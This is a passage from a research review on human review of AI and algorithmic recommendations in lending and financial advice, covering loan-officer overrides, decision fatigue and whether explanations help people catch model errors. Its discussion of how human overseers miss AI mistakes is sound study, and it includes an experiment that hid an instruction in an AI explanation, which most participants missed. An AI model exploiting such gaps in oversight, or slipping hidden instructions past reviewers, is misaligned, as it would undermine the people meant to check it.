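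Lonkar separates early warnings, such as unfamiliar documents and growing queues, from measures of accuracy, such as audit results and later corrections. A rise in unfamiliar documents is a reason to audit more files, but neither the presence nor the absence of warnings shows whether the agent is still accurate.

Early monitoring helps most with inputs, but it can't show whether a probability of 86% was right. To find that out, the firm still has to test the program's assumptions, which requires the disclosure that supporters of testing sometimes hope to avoid.

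### Suitability has no answer key

An auditor can prove that $45,000 moved between two accounts, but has no reference answer for whether a one-in-seven chance of running out of money is acceptable to this couple. Two competent advisers might disagree about that, so a test that treated one adviser's opinion as the correct answer would mostly measure agreement with that adviser.

Agreement among AI judges wouldn't settle whether a financial plan is suitable. Rao and Callison-Burch compared AI and human ratings of essays, conversations and other texts on graded scales, where the right score is partly a matter of judgement. On all seven sets, the AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. Five AI reviewers that all rated a plan suitable might therefore be applying a standard that few clients or advisers share.

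Supporters of testing can still point to many checks that bear on the judgement. A program can flag a plan that puts 80% in shares for a client who has said they couldn't bear a large loss, or a plan that ignores a debt in the client's file. Several advisers can assess the same sample of plans without seeing each other's answers, and the firm can use wide disagreement to identify plans that need a longer conversation. The firm can also phone a random sample of clients and ask what would happen under their plan if markets fell by half. A client who can't answer may have accepted a plan that doesn't suit them.

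These checks find unsuitable plans more easily than they confirm suitable ones, so they are a weak reason to remove the adviser from suitability decisions. A random audit can show that someone asked the couple about their daughter's deposit, but not how much of their own security the couple should give up to pay for it.

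## How much information professionals use, and whether they correct the model

Sending doubtful cases to a person helps only if that person gets enough of them right. Chatrath and colleagues had to assume a success rate for their clinicians. With lenders' records, researchers can instead estimate how much of a file a loan officer uses and whether the officer's changes to a model's recommendation make money.

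### How many facts a loan officer uses

In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Liu (2020) studied more than 30,000 small-business loans that a Chinese lender made from 2011 to 2015. The loan officers had no model to help them. For each applicant, they saw 70 items of hard information, including credit history and business accounts, as well as photographs of the business. They could also phone the applicant, relatives or co-workers. Every borrower paid about the same interest rate, so the officers mainly decided how much to lend. The lender assigned applicants to officers at random, so differences between officers' loans came from the officers, not their applicants.

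Liu trained a machine-learning model to predict repayment from the hard information and tested it on loans it hadn't seen. The test kept each month's loan sizes the same and changed only who received them. The applicant the model ranked safest got the month's largest loan, the next safest got the second largest, and so on, with no one getting more than they had asked for. Liu estimated that this would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%, though the lender never actually allocated loans this way.

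To see what the officers did differently, Liu trained a separate model to imitate each one. The file had 205 variables, counting each category of something like industry separately. Of these, 147 were useful in the repayment model, but the officers' decisions reflected only 25 to 56. Officers also seem to have added up the good and bad points one by one. They largely missed combinations, such as a degree mattering more in some industries than in others.

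Among the facts they did use, officers overreacted to strikingly bad figures, such as a large drop in cash flow, and cut those borrowers' loans by more than the risk justified. Such figures were more common among borrowers who defaulted, 28.1% of whom had at least one accounting figure in the worst 5% for all borrowers, compared with 15.8% of those who didn't default.

Officers also used the same figures to decide where to ask questions, and they gathered more soft information after seeing one. Liu (2022), the published version of the paper, calls these figures "red flags" and measures soft information as the part of a loan's size that the hard information can't explain. That part must include the effect of the officer's mood as well as what the officer learned on the phone, but it predicted profit, so some of it was real knowledge.

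This is good evidence that trained people can't absorb a whole file, even one with far fewer entries than the invented couple's 5,400 transactions. It is weaker evidence about review, because an officer checking a model's recommendation only needs to notice when the model is wrong, not weigh 147 variables again.

### People against full automation in car loans

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending, with 140,000 applications according to the 2020 working paper. Loans that an algorithm approved and priced earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans that people handled. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people's results got much worse on riskier and more complex ones, while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady.

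That is awkward for a firm that plans to automate the easy cases and give people the hard ones. However, Jansen and colleagues compared human decisions with full automation, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have decided if they had seen the algorithm's answer. The gap may also reflect incentives as well as attention. It was wider where officers' incentives were more likely to conflict with the lender's, and some officers may have underpriced loans to win business.

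### Officers who can overrule the model

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest match to an adviser reviewing an agent's draft, using internal records from another Chinese small-business lender. The company relied on loan officers until 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023. A cap on interest rates then stopped the AI from charging risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, and the AI rejected so many applicants that the company hired loan officers again.

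The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to write a report that recommends approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. An officer reads the report, meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, and makes the final decision.

These officers often overruled the AI, which had recommended refusing 61% of the 18,490 approved loans from 2024 in the study. They also changed the terms.

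| Average terms | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |

To find out whether the changes paid off, Chen and colleagues calculated for each loan:

officer's contribution = (actual profit − estimated profit on the AI's terms) ÷ amount lent

In Chen and colleagues' worked example, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, but the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company made a profit of 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume that under the AI's lower limit, the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid on the same schedule, for a profit of 3,491 yuan. The officer's decision therefore added 2,442 yuan in profit, or 2.44% of the amount lent.

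Across all the loans, the officers' changes lowered earnings by an average of about 0.5% of the amount lent. The officers' terms earned 223 yuan less per loan than the AI's would have, or about 1.7% of the profit. The median difference was almost zero, and the officers' terms earned more than the AI's would have on 52% of loans. The average is negative because the losses were much larger than the gains. In the worst 1% of cases, the officer's changes lost at least 27% of the amount lent, while in the best 1% they gained at least 11%. Most of the difference came from the size of the loan, so the worst cases were probably loans that the officer had enlarged and the borrower didn't repay.

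### What the −0.5% leaves out

The AI suggests terms even when it recommends refusal, and Chen and colleagues use those terms to estimate its profit. For 61% of the loans, the figure therefore compares the officer's terms with the AI's terms for a loan it recommended refusing. It doesn't compare making the loan with refusing it, even though the company brought officers back to correct excessive refusals. An officer who approved a sound borrower the AI had rejected may have earned the company a profit it would otherwise have missed, but could still have a negative score for charging too little. Chen and colleagues report that loans only the officer approved earned less than loans both approved, but they don't publish the amount.

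The data also exclude every application an officer turned down, so they don't show whether officers rejected good customers or caught fraud that the AI missed. The estimate assumes that borrowers would have repaid the same way on the AI's terms. Someone paying 18% could well default more often than someone paying 14.5%, in which case the estimate overstates how well the AI would have done.

The −0.5% is therefore a reasonable measure of how well officers changed the terms of loans they approved, but not of whether the company was right to employ them.

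### When officers helped and when they did harm

Chen and colleagues had access to the comments officers wrote to justify each decision and the time of approval. They used these and other records to test three influences: soft information; incentives and personal ties; and "cognitive constraints", their term for limits on the officer's attention and experience. Each figure below is the difference in the officer's contribution between loans with the feature and loans without it, in percentage points of the amount lent.

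| Feature of the loan | What it stands for | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions support from the borrower's family | Soft information | +0.86 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit | Soft information | +0.60 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | Personal tie | −1.05 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in loans approved | Incentive | −0.70 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | Complexity | −1.39 |
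| Officer has little recent experience of the industry | Inexperience | −0.68 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | Fatigue | −0.24 |

The comments about lawsuits show what officers can learn by talking to borrowers. One officer noted that a borrower with a pending case was the plaintiff, which makes an apparent warning sign neutral or even favorable. Soft information also made more difference when the officer overruled the AI's recommendation to refuse. In those cases, a comment explaining a lawsuit was associated with an extra 1.07 points, but there was no clear gain when the AI had recommended approval.

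Chen and colleagues conclude that cognitive constraints matter most. In their introduction, they attribute 38% of the statistical model's explanatory power to measures of these constraints, 14% to incentives and ties, and 10% to soft information. In the detailed results, the figures are 33%, 18% and 9%. The ranking is the same in both, but it is fragile because 30 of the 33 percentage points come from a single measure, whether the borrower had loans from other lenders.

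That measure might reflect risk more than confusion. On average, officers lent more than the AI recommended, so a borrower already in debt elsewhere would tend to produce a bigger loss even if the officer understood the case perfectly. The statistical model also explains only about 3% of the variation in officers' contributions. A third of that is about 1%, far too little to say that overload explains most of officers' mistakes.

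A change in the company's bonus rules is more informative. From July 2024, the company gave equal weight to how many loans officers approved and how many defaulted. It had previously paid less explicit attention to defaults. After the change, the penalty for sharing a home province shrank from 1.58 points to a statistically unclear 0.40, and the gain from family-support comments rose from 0.41 to 1.34. But the loss on borrowers with other loans doubled from about 1 point to 2, and a peak-hour penalty appeared. Better incentives apparently made officers use what they knew, but did not increase their capacity to handle complicated cases. There was no comparison group, so something else that changed in mid-2024 could be responsible.

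An earlier experiment offers more support for human judgement. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), as described by Chen and colleagues, studied firms that offer trade credit, which gives customers time to pay for goods. All the lenders saw an automated recommendation, and half were given more freedom to depart from it. The extra freedom led to a larger fall in credit risk on average, especially for private customers without social media accounts, about whom the model presumably had less data. Because the researchers controlled who got the freedom, this is stronger evidence about overrides than a comparison with estimated profits, although trade credit is short-term and carries no explicit interest rate.

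### Professionals who followed fair and biased advice equally

Lending data show whether an override turned out well but not whether the officer could tell good advice from bad. The European Commission's research centre tested something close to that ability in the summer of 2023. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, which involved 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

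The applicants were real people who had already done a task. Would-be employees had added up as many sums as they could in five minutes, and would-be borrowers had decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to the lender. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. A third of the professionals decided without AI grades. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The instructions explained which kind of AI had produced the grades and warned that relying on the generic one could lead to discrimination.

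The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but not very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time, but the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

The advice still had some influence. Professionals working alone tended to favour women, but that preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, reports that people were just as likely to follow either system but doesn't mention how rarely they followed them, so a reader could easily mistake the result for over-reliance. The final paper describes this rare use of the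 advice as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to use a model's advice even when it is good.

These professionals rejected a lot of advice but were no better at rejecting biased advice, which is evidence against the idea that a reviewer acts as a filter. The result is weaker evidence about factual errors, because biased advice isn't necessarily inaccurate. The generic AI predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one in the researchers' own checks, so a participant who cared only about the payment had no reason to trust it less. Participants also chose between two strangers described by six characteristics, without the conversation from which a loan officer or an adviser learns most.

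In follow-up interviews, 13 participants asked for guidance on when to override the model and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. They also said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. So a firm that wants reviewers to override profitable but unfair recommendations would have to tell them to do so.

### Cases that don't fit the form

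Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, interviewed 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders, on consumer loans of up to about €1 million. German banks use software that gives each application a green, yellow or red light. Green means the branch adviser should generally approve the application, and red means the adviser should refuse it. Yellow sends it to a risk analyst, who looks at further criteria and can decide largely independently of the software.

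Staff can also bypass the software when a case doesn't fit. One bank adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the system treated him as having no income. Another bank employee recalled handling a home loan for parents on parental leave entirely by hand. In both cases the missing fact was simple and the form had no field for it, so the employee corrected the model without having to understand how it worked.

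The bank staff Züger and colleagues interviewed used software that follows fixed rules set by the bank's managers, but staff who used it every day called it AI and sometimes greatly overestimated what it could do. Human discretion could also go wrong. One adviser described colleagues who refused a sound customer because the bank had once lost money in the same industry. Züger and colleagues didn't measure how often staff corrected an error or introduced one, so the interviews show how soft information gets into a decision but not whether it improves the decision.

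The interviews also suggest why an employee might notice the software's mistake and not correct it. If a bank punishes employees when a loan fails after they overrode the software, but not when a loan the software approved fails, following the software is safer for the employee.

### Do tired reviewers decide worse?

If attention runs out during the day, a firm could improve its reviews by scheduling them better. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, looked for this decline in attention in 26,501 decisions that 30 credit officers at a large bank made in March 2016. The officers were ruling on requests for easier terms from businesses that were struggling to repay. The bank's algorithm handled about 65,000 straightforward requests itself and left the difficult ones to the officers, who each decided an average of 46 a day.

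A typical request had a 36% chance of approval before 11 a.m. and a 32% chance between noon and 2 p.m. The approval rate recovered in mid-afternoon and fell again after 5 p.m. Baer and Schnall interpret this as decision fatigue, in which a tired person falls back on the easiest option, here a refusal. They estimate that if the morning approval rate had lasted all day, the bank would have approved 569 more requests and had 32 more loans repaid, which would have been worth $509,023 to the bank that month.

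The pattern in approvals is fairly convincing, because an electronic queue assigned the cases and those decided around midday were no riskier than the others. The cost estimate is much less certain. It depends on 32 loans that average about $16,000 each, although the median balance was under $4,000, and it assumes that approval made customers more likely to repay. Officers may instead have approved customers who had better prospects for reasons not recorded in the data. The bank also didn't log when officers took breaks, so the study uses time of day as a proxy for fatigue. Chen and colleagues similarly use peak hours and the half hour before dinner, and neither measure had a clear effect once they accounted for the other influences.

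Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. Because the mix of cases can change with the time of day, they compared nurses near the end of a morning shift with nurses who had just started an afternoon shift, during the hours when the shifts overlapped. Callers reached either group more or less at random. The researchers also compared calls before and after breaks. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and found that the results were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the effect they predicted.

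Results from nurses may not apply to loan officers, and a small effect could still exist. But the better-designed study found no effect, so a firm shouldn't expect much from moving reviews to the morning. The number of cases may matter more than the time of day. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* lists an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts, which were less accurate when the analyst had already issued many that day. Fatigue may not be the cause, though, because analysts might leave the companies they know least until last.

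### What carries over to investment advisers

None of these studies observed investment advisers reviewing AI recommendations for their clients. The closest professionals studied were financial analysts, who predict company earnings without a client present. Conclusions about advisers are therefore inferences, and they are more reliable for some parts of the job than for others.

Liu's results probably apply to checking inputs. Just as the loan officers were drawn to a collapse in cash flow, an adviser scanning a list of the couple's largest payments would be drawn to the $45,000 transfer and could ask about it. A transfer of $400 a month recorded as spending would add $4,800 a year to the plan's spending but attract much less attention. A missing inflation adjustment has no striking figure to notice. If advisers behave like loan officers, they will find large, odd-looking mistakes but miss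 small repeated ones and omissions, which software should look for.

For suitability, the most relevant finding is that officers did better when they recorded information the AI lacked, such as a relative's willingness to help. Advisers have more of this information, since they may have known a client for years, not just met them for 30 minutes. The German examples suggest that such information helps most when one missing fact changes the answer. It probably helps less when the adviser only feels that the model's recommendation is too cautious.

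The findings on personal ties apply less well to advisers, because the lending studies measure the lender's profit. An officer who gives someone from home a lower interest rate costs the lender money but helps the borrower, and an adviser is supposed to help the client. Closeness could still do harm if it made the adviser reluctant to tell the couple that they can't afford to spend $80,000 a year, but the lending studies don't measure that.

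Advisers also find it harder to learn from their overrides. The Chinese lender could factor default rates into its officers' bonuses within a year, but an adviser who cuts the couple's shares from 80% of their savings to 50% gets no such early feedback.

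## Whether seeing the workings helps people find errors

Supporters of disclosure expect that seeing a model's workings will help advisers find mistakes in a plan before the client acts on it. This matters when an adviser won't learn for years whether the plan was sound. Researchers test this by giving groups the same recommendations with different explanations and comparing how well each group decides. The results conflict. In some experiments, people caught fewer mistakes when they could see the model's workings, but loan evaluators at an Asian lender made better decisions when they could see them.

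### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a model. The model was a formula that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and added a fixed amount for each, including $350,000 for every bathroom. Some participants could see these amounts, and others saw only the price the model predicted.

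Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and both versions of the model gave the same price in nearly every case. The groups therefore received nearly the same advice and differed only in what they could see of the model.

Most of the apartments were ordinary, but the last two had unusual layouts. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, and the other was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model counted every bathroom at full value and priced both apartments far too high, so a participant who noticed the odd layout should have estimated a price well below the model's.

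People who saw the two-feature formula understood the model best. Their guesses of its predictions were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than the other groups did. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. They were also less accurate on the two-bathroom apartment, whose real selling price was known. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected a visible formula to help people catch the mistakes. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

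In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they learned anything about the model, then revised their estimates. This time the visible formula did no detectable harm. In the fourth, some participants saw a message marking the strange apartments as possible outliers. Their average estimates for the three-bathroom apartment were as follows.

| | Formula visible | Formula hidden |
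|---|---|---|
| No warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| Warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |

The warning lowered everyone's estimates and removed the gap between the groups. The apartment was invented, so we can't tell how far $1.27 million is from the right price, only that it is further from the model's mistaken estimate.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the visible formula caused information overload, with the detail on the screen keeping people from noticing the odd layout. "Overload" may be the wrong word, because a formula with two numbers is not much to take in, and the number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistakes. The formula may instead have drawn people's attention away from the apartment. The participants were also members of the public, and a Manhattan estate agent would probably have noticed the three bathrooms without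 a warning.

### The Financial Conduct Authority's trial

A larger trial, reported in *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), used decisions closer to those in finance. It showed 8,860 British adults five credit card applications and asked them to imagine being each applicant. An algorithm had helped the lender accept or reject each application. Participants knew the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for every decision they correctly accepted or challenged.

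Two of the decisions were correct, and the other three were wrongful rejections. In one case, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that didn't appear in the applicant's profile. In another, the algorithm relied entirely on debt collection accounts and rejected someone who earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of their credit limit. In the third, it didn't factor in the applicant's £280,000 income.

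Each participant received one of four explanations, chosen at random. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces their wording. The simplest listed all six items of data available to the algorithm, with the source of each, the average for past applicants, and a warning that the algorithm didn't always use them all. Another listed only the features the algorithm had used, how important each one was, and whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval. A third added the averages and sources for those features. The fullest version also stated the decision rule. For one accepted applicant, the rule was in effect to accept anyone with no debt collection accounts and no late payments in the past 24 months.

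The table shows the share of participants who challenged each wrongful rejection.

| Explanation | Wrong data | Reliance on one feature | Ignored income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 92% | 77% | 51% |
| Features used | 94% | 71% | 40% |
| Features used, averages and sources | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| The same, plus the decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% |

More than 90% of every group accepted the two correct decisions. Seeing the workings slightly reduced the share of people who missed wrong data, from about 8% to 6%, but the decision rule removed most of that gain. The workings did much more harm when the algorithm's logic was wrong. Fewer than a third of participants given the fullest explanation challenged the decision that ignored a £280,000 income, compared with half of those who saw only the list of data.

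People didn't notice that they were doing worse. With the simplest explanation, 72% felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, and the figure was 4 to 6 percentage points higher in the other groups. The groups that saw the workings were also 12 to 16 points more likely to say they had enough information. A lender that chose its explanation by asking customers which they liked would probably choose a less effective one.

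### Two possible reasons for the harm

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that a false debt collection account is easier to spot on a page that lists only the features used, because the page has fewer rows. The second, about "confirmatory information", is that people who see the algorithm's logic check whether it was followed and forget to ask whether it makes sense. They call both hypotheses speculative because they didn't design the trial to test them.

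The results for the decision rule support the confirmatory hypothesis. The two fullest explanations differed only in whether they included the rule, so the rule must have caused the difference in results. Including it cut the share of people who challenged the reliance on one feature by 12 percentage points and the share who challenged the ignored income by 5. When the rule shown leads to rejection and the algorithm rejected the applicant, the decision appears correct.

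The other comparisons are less clear, because the simplest explanation was also the only one that always included income. Everyone could see the £280,000 in the applicant's profile, but only one group saw it again in the explanation. Some of the harm may have come from leaving out the data the algorithm ignored rather than from showing the workings. A page that listed the features used and, separately, the data ignored might have done better than all four, but Belton and colleagues didn't test one.

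The faults in the algorithm's logic are also partly a matter of opinion, unlike the errors in its data, which could be checked directly. The researchers scored answers about the logic against the predictions of their own simplified model of who misses payments, but a cautious lender might reject a rich applicant with unpaid debts.

Listing the features used raised detection of wrong data by about 2 points and lowered detection of ignored income by 11. Such a list would therefore help people catch more errors overall only if wrong data were more than about five times as common as ignored facts.

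The invented couple's plan contains both kinds of error. The $45,000 transfer is wrong data, and inflation is a relevant fact that the program ignores. The trial gives some reason to doubt that the line "withdrawals stay at $80,000 in every year" would be enough for an adviser to notice the missing inflation adjustment. An adviser might check that every yearly figure is $80,000 and move on. Still, advisers deal with inflation regularly in their work, whereas few of the trial's participants could have had much practice at judging credit rules.

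### Loan evaluators who benefited from explanations

The best evidence for disclosure comes from professional loan evaluators. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) report a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information the evaluators had, whether the evaluators worked with an AI, and whether the AI explained its decisions.

W. P. Carey News' *Better together*, an article from Lu's business school, says some evaluators saw 12 common items, such as income, home ownership and payment history. Others saw about 70, including online shopping, phone use, spending on games, and how often the applicant visited places such as malls and hospitals. The article gives these default rates.

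| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The company before it introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone, with about 70 items | 10.6% |
| AI alone, with about 70 items | 5.2% |
| Evaluators and AI, with about 70 items and explanations | 3.1% |

The combination in the last row had about 21 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans than the AI alone. Evaluators did not improve on the AI's results when they had only the extra data or only the explanations.

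Lu and Zhang conclude that having both prompted the evaluators to think again. When the AI's reasons mentioned an unfamiliar feature, evaluators connected it with other facts that the AI had overlooked. For example, the AI relied heavily on online gaming as a sign of creditworthiness, which biased its decisions because men play more than women. By thinking again, the evaluators reduced the gap between the sexes.

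This seems to conflict with evidence that loan officers without a model use only a fraction of a long file. But these evaluators didn't have to weigh 70 items from scratch, because the AI had already done so and its explanation showed them where to look. With only 12 items, they probably had too few other facts to compare with the AI's reasons.

A default rate is an incomplete measure because a lender can lower it by rejecting more applicants. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) compared limited and rich information, with and without the algorithm's reasons, and found that evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that combining the two reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing the number of bad loans.

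### Better overrides, not many more of them

According to Lu, showing the algorithm's reasons did not substantially change how often evaluators disagreed with it, but it made their disagreements more accurate. A simple sum shows why that matters:

net gain = mistakes corrected − correct recommendations spoiled

The same override rate can leave a lender with more bad decisions or fewer. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and an evaluator overrides 40, or 4%. If 15 of those 40 were wrong, the evaluator corrects 15 mistakes but spoils 25 good recommendations, so the lender ends up with 10 more bad decisions than if it had followed the AI. If seeing the AI's reasons helps the evaluator choose which recommendations to override, and 30 of the 40 were wrong, the lender ends up with 20 fewer.

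Wang and colleagues found that evaluators rightly disagreed with the algorithm when it contradicted itself. Evaluators can notice a contradiction without understanding the whole model. For instance, if an AI recommends refusing a loan but most of the factors it highlights favour the borrower, something is probably wrong. When evaluators' judgement differed from the algorithm's in more general ways, they disagreed more often but got no better results, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

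*The Power of Disagreement* and *1 + 1 > 2?* share two authors and have nearly the same design, so they may well draw on the same experiment. It is safer to treat them as one strong piece of evidence than as two.

### The effort of checking an explanation

An explanation can contain everything needed to find a mistake and still be too much trouble to use. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they expect to gain. They tested this in five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit from a maze with a simulated AI's help.

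When the AI highlighted its route through a maze, people could check the answer by seeing whether the line went through a wall. This reduced over-reliance in difficult mazes, because following the line was much easier than solving the maze. It made little difference in easy mazes, since people could find the exit themselves. Explanations that took more effort to read were less useful. People also relied less on wrong answers when they stood to earn more for being right.

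Checking a table that matches transfers between the couple's accounts is like checking the highlighted route, because the adviser only has to look along a row. Finding the same $45,000 in a list of 5,400 transactions is more like solving the maze.

Records of what an agent did can have the same drawback. Microsoft Research's *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants found the usual step-by-step record cumbersome. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. Checking was difficult partly because the agent had made its own assumptions, and partly because people changed their minds about what counted as a correct answer. An adviser could also find a log of the planning agent's actions hard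 to check.

Many people barely read an AI's explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers also hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation missed the instruction.

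The 87% figure overstates the problem. Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid the instruction too well. They also placed it in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. A person who has just reached the same answer has little reason to read on. In general, participants spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with them.

Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's advice. However, the AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so they could have done as well by copying the AI every time.

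This may be why participants in the apartment study did better when they made their own estimates first. An adviser who has already guessed that the couple spend about $65,000 a year has a reason to look into the $80,000. Without a figure in mind, the adviser has nothing to compare the finished plan with, and 86% looks reasonable.

### When people would rather not know

Some reviewers avoid explanations because they suspect what the explanations will show. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers for a private American lender, with real loans of $10,000 at stake. There were 2,512 participants, according to Rand (2026) in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*. Each considered two unemployed borrowers. The AI rated one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer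 borrower, or override it and fund both.

*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants who earned a bonus if the loans were repaid were keener than others to see the prediction but more likely to avoid the explanation, especially if they knew it might involve race and gender. In one version of the experiment, the bonus made people about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation.

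Participants had a reason to avoid the AI's explanations, because those who learned that it had penalised non-white or female borrowers were more likely to override its profitable recommendation. The bonus had almost no effect on avoidance when the researchers replaced race and gender with arbitrary details. In the preregistered design (Chan, 2025, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*), the arbitrary detail was whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even.

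Advisers could face a similar temptation. An adviser who shares in the fees a firm receives has a reason not to open an explanation that might reveal the agent favoured a fund because it pays the firm a higher fee. Chan's experiment didn't test this, but it suggests that a firm should show such information automatically instead of making advisers click to see it.

Chan's second experiment, which involved no conflict over fairness, may matter more for advisers. An AI had labelled a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation showing whether this was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent that time studying full-time for a professional certificate.

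Participants given that information were willing to pay 25.6% less for the explanation. It should have been worth more to them, because if the gap was the reason for the label, they now knew that the AI had misread it. The amount they would pay rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided them through the logic.

The couple's adviser could make the same mistake. An adviser who knows about the daughter's deposit has more reason to check which facts the plan used, because the deposit may not be among them. But an adviser who knows the family well may feel that a list of those facts would add nothing. Soft information is most useful to a reviewer who also knows what information the model lacked, and Chan's result suggests that people don't realize this without help.

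### Why the results conflict

An explanation seems to help most when it shows a mistake next to something that contradicts it. In the credit card trial, more than 90% of people noticed a debt collection account that wasn't in the applicant's profile. In the mazes, a wrong route ran through a wall. The loan evaluators responded to an algorithm that contradicted itself. With the ignored income, there was no contradiction to notice because the algorithm had followed its rule exactly, so people could object only by imagining a better rule.

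This is also why ease of checking matters so much. A reviewer can see in seconds that two figures disagree, but can notice that something is missing only if they know what should be there.

Software can sometimes expose an omission by showing a figure that conflicts with the rest of the plan. The plan could show that the couple's $80,000 withdrawal in the thirtieth year would buy only what about $38,000 buys today. Few advisers who saw that line would accidentally approve a plan that more than halves the couple's standard of living. However, someone has to suspect a problem with inflation before adding the line. Comparing the plan with one from a second program doesn't require that suspicion, provided the second program accounts for inflation.

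The amount of information is a weaker explanation for the differences. Loan evaluators did best with the most data, a formula with two numbers did harm, and the longest list of data in the credit card trial was the best at exposing ignored facts. These results suggest that what an explanation draws attention to can matter more than its length. They don't rule out overload, since none of these people had to read anything like 5,400 transactions.

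Expertise probably matters too. The apartment and credit card experiments tested members of the public, while the loan evaluators judged applicants as part of their work. But the studies differed in so many other ways that nobody can say how much of the gap is due to expertise.

One study suggests that experience isn't enough for reviewers to benefit from an AI's explanations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes research from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators judged innovation proposals. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that they worked without AI, with only a recommendation from a language model, or with a recommendation and written reasons. The reasons made the advice more persuasive but did not make decisions more accurate, and may have made them less accurate. The study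 measured accuracy against the judgments of four experts, and judging a proposal's promise is more like judging whether a financial recommendation is suitable than finding a wrong number in it. Both articles are second-hand accounts, so the result deserves less weight than that of the credit card trial.

The proportion of wrong recommendations differs too. Three of the five credit card recommendations were wrong, so anything that made people more trusting was bound to look harmful. The microloan algorithm was usually right, so needless overrides were a greater danger there. An explanation that persuaded evaluators to accept good recommendations could have improved results without helping them find any mistakes. This can't fully explain the gains, because Lu attributes them to corrected mistakes. But the credit card trial may not predict the overall results of a firm whose agent is right 95%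 of the time.

Incentives affect how carefully people check and whether they look at explanations. People in the maze experiments checked more carefully when the reward was larger, and Chan's participants avoided explanations that could have cost them money. An adviser who is paid for each completed plan has little reason to open an explanation, even if it is excellent.

### Which explanations researchers have tested

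These experiments cover some kinds of disclosure much better than others.

| Disclosure | Who tested it | Result |
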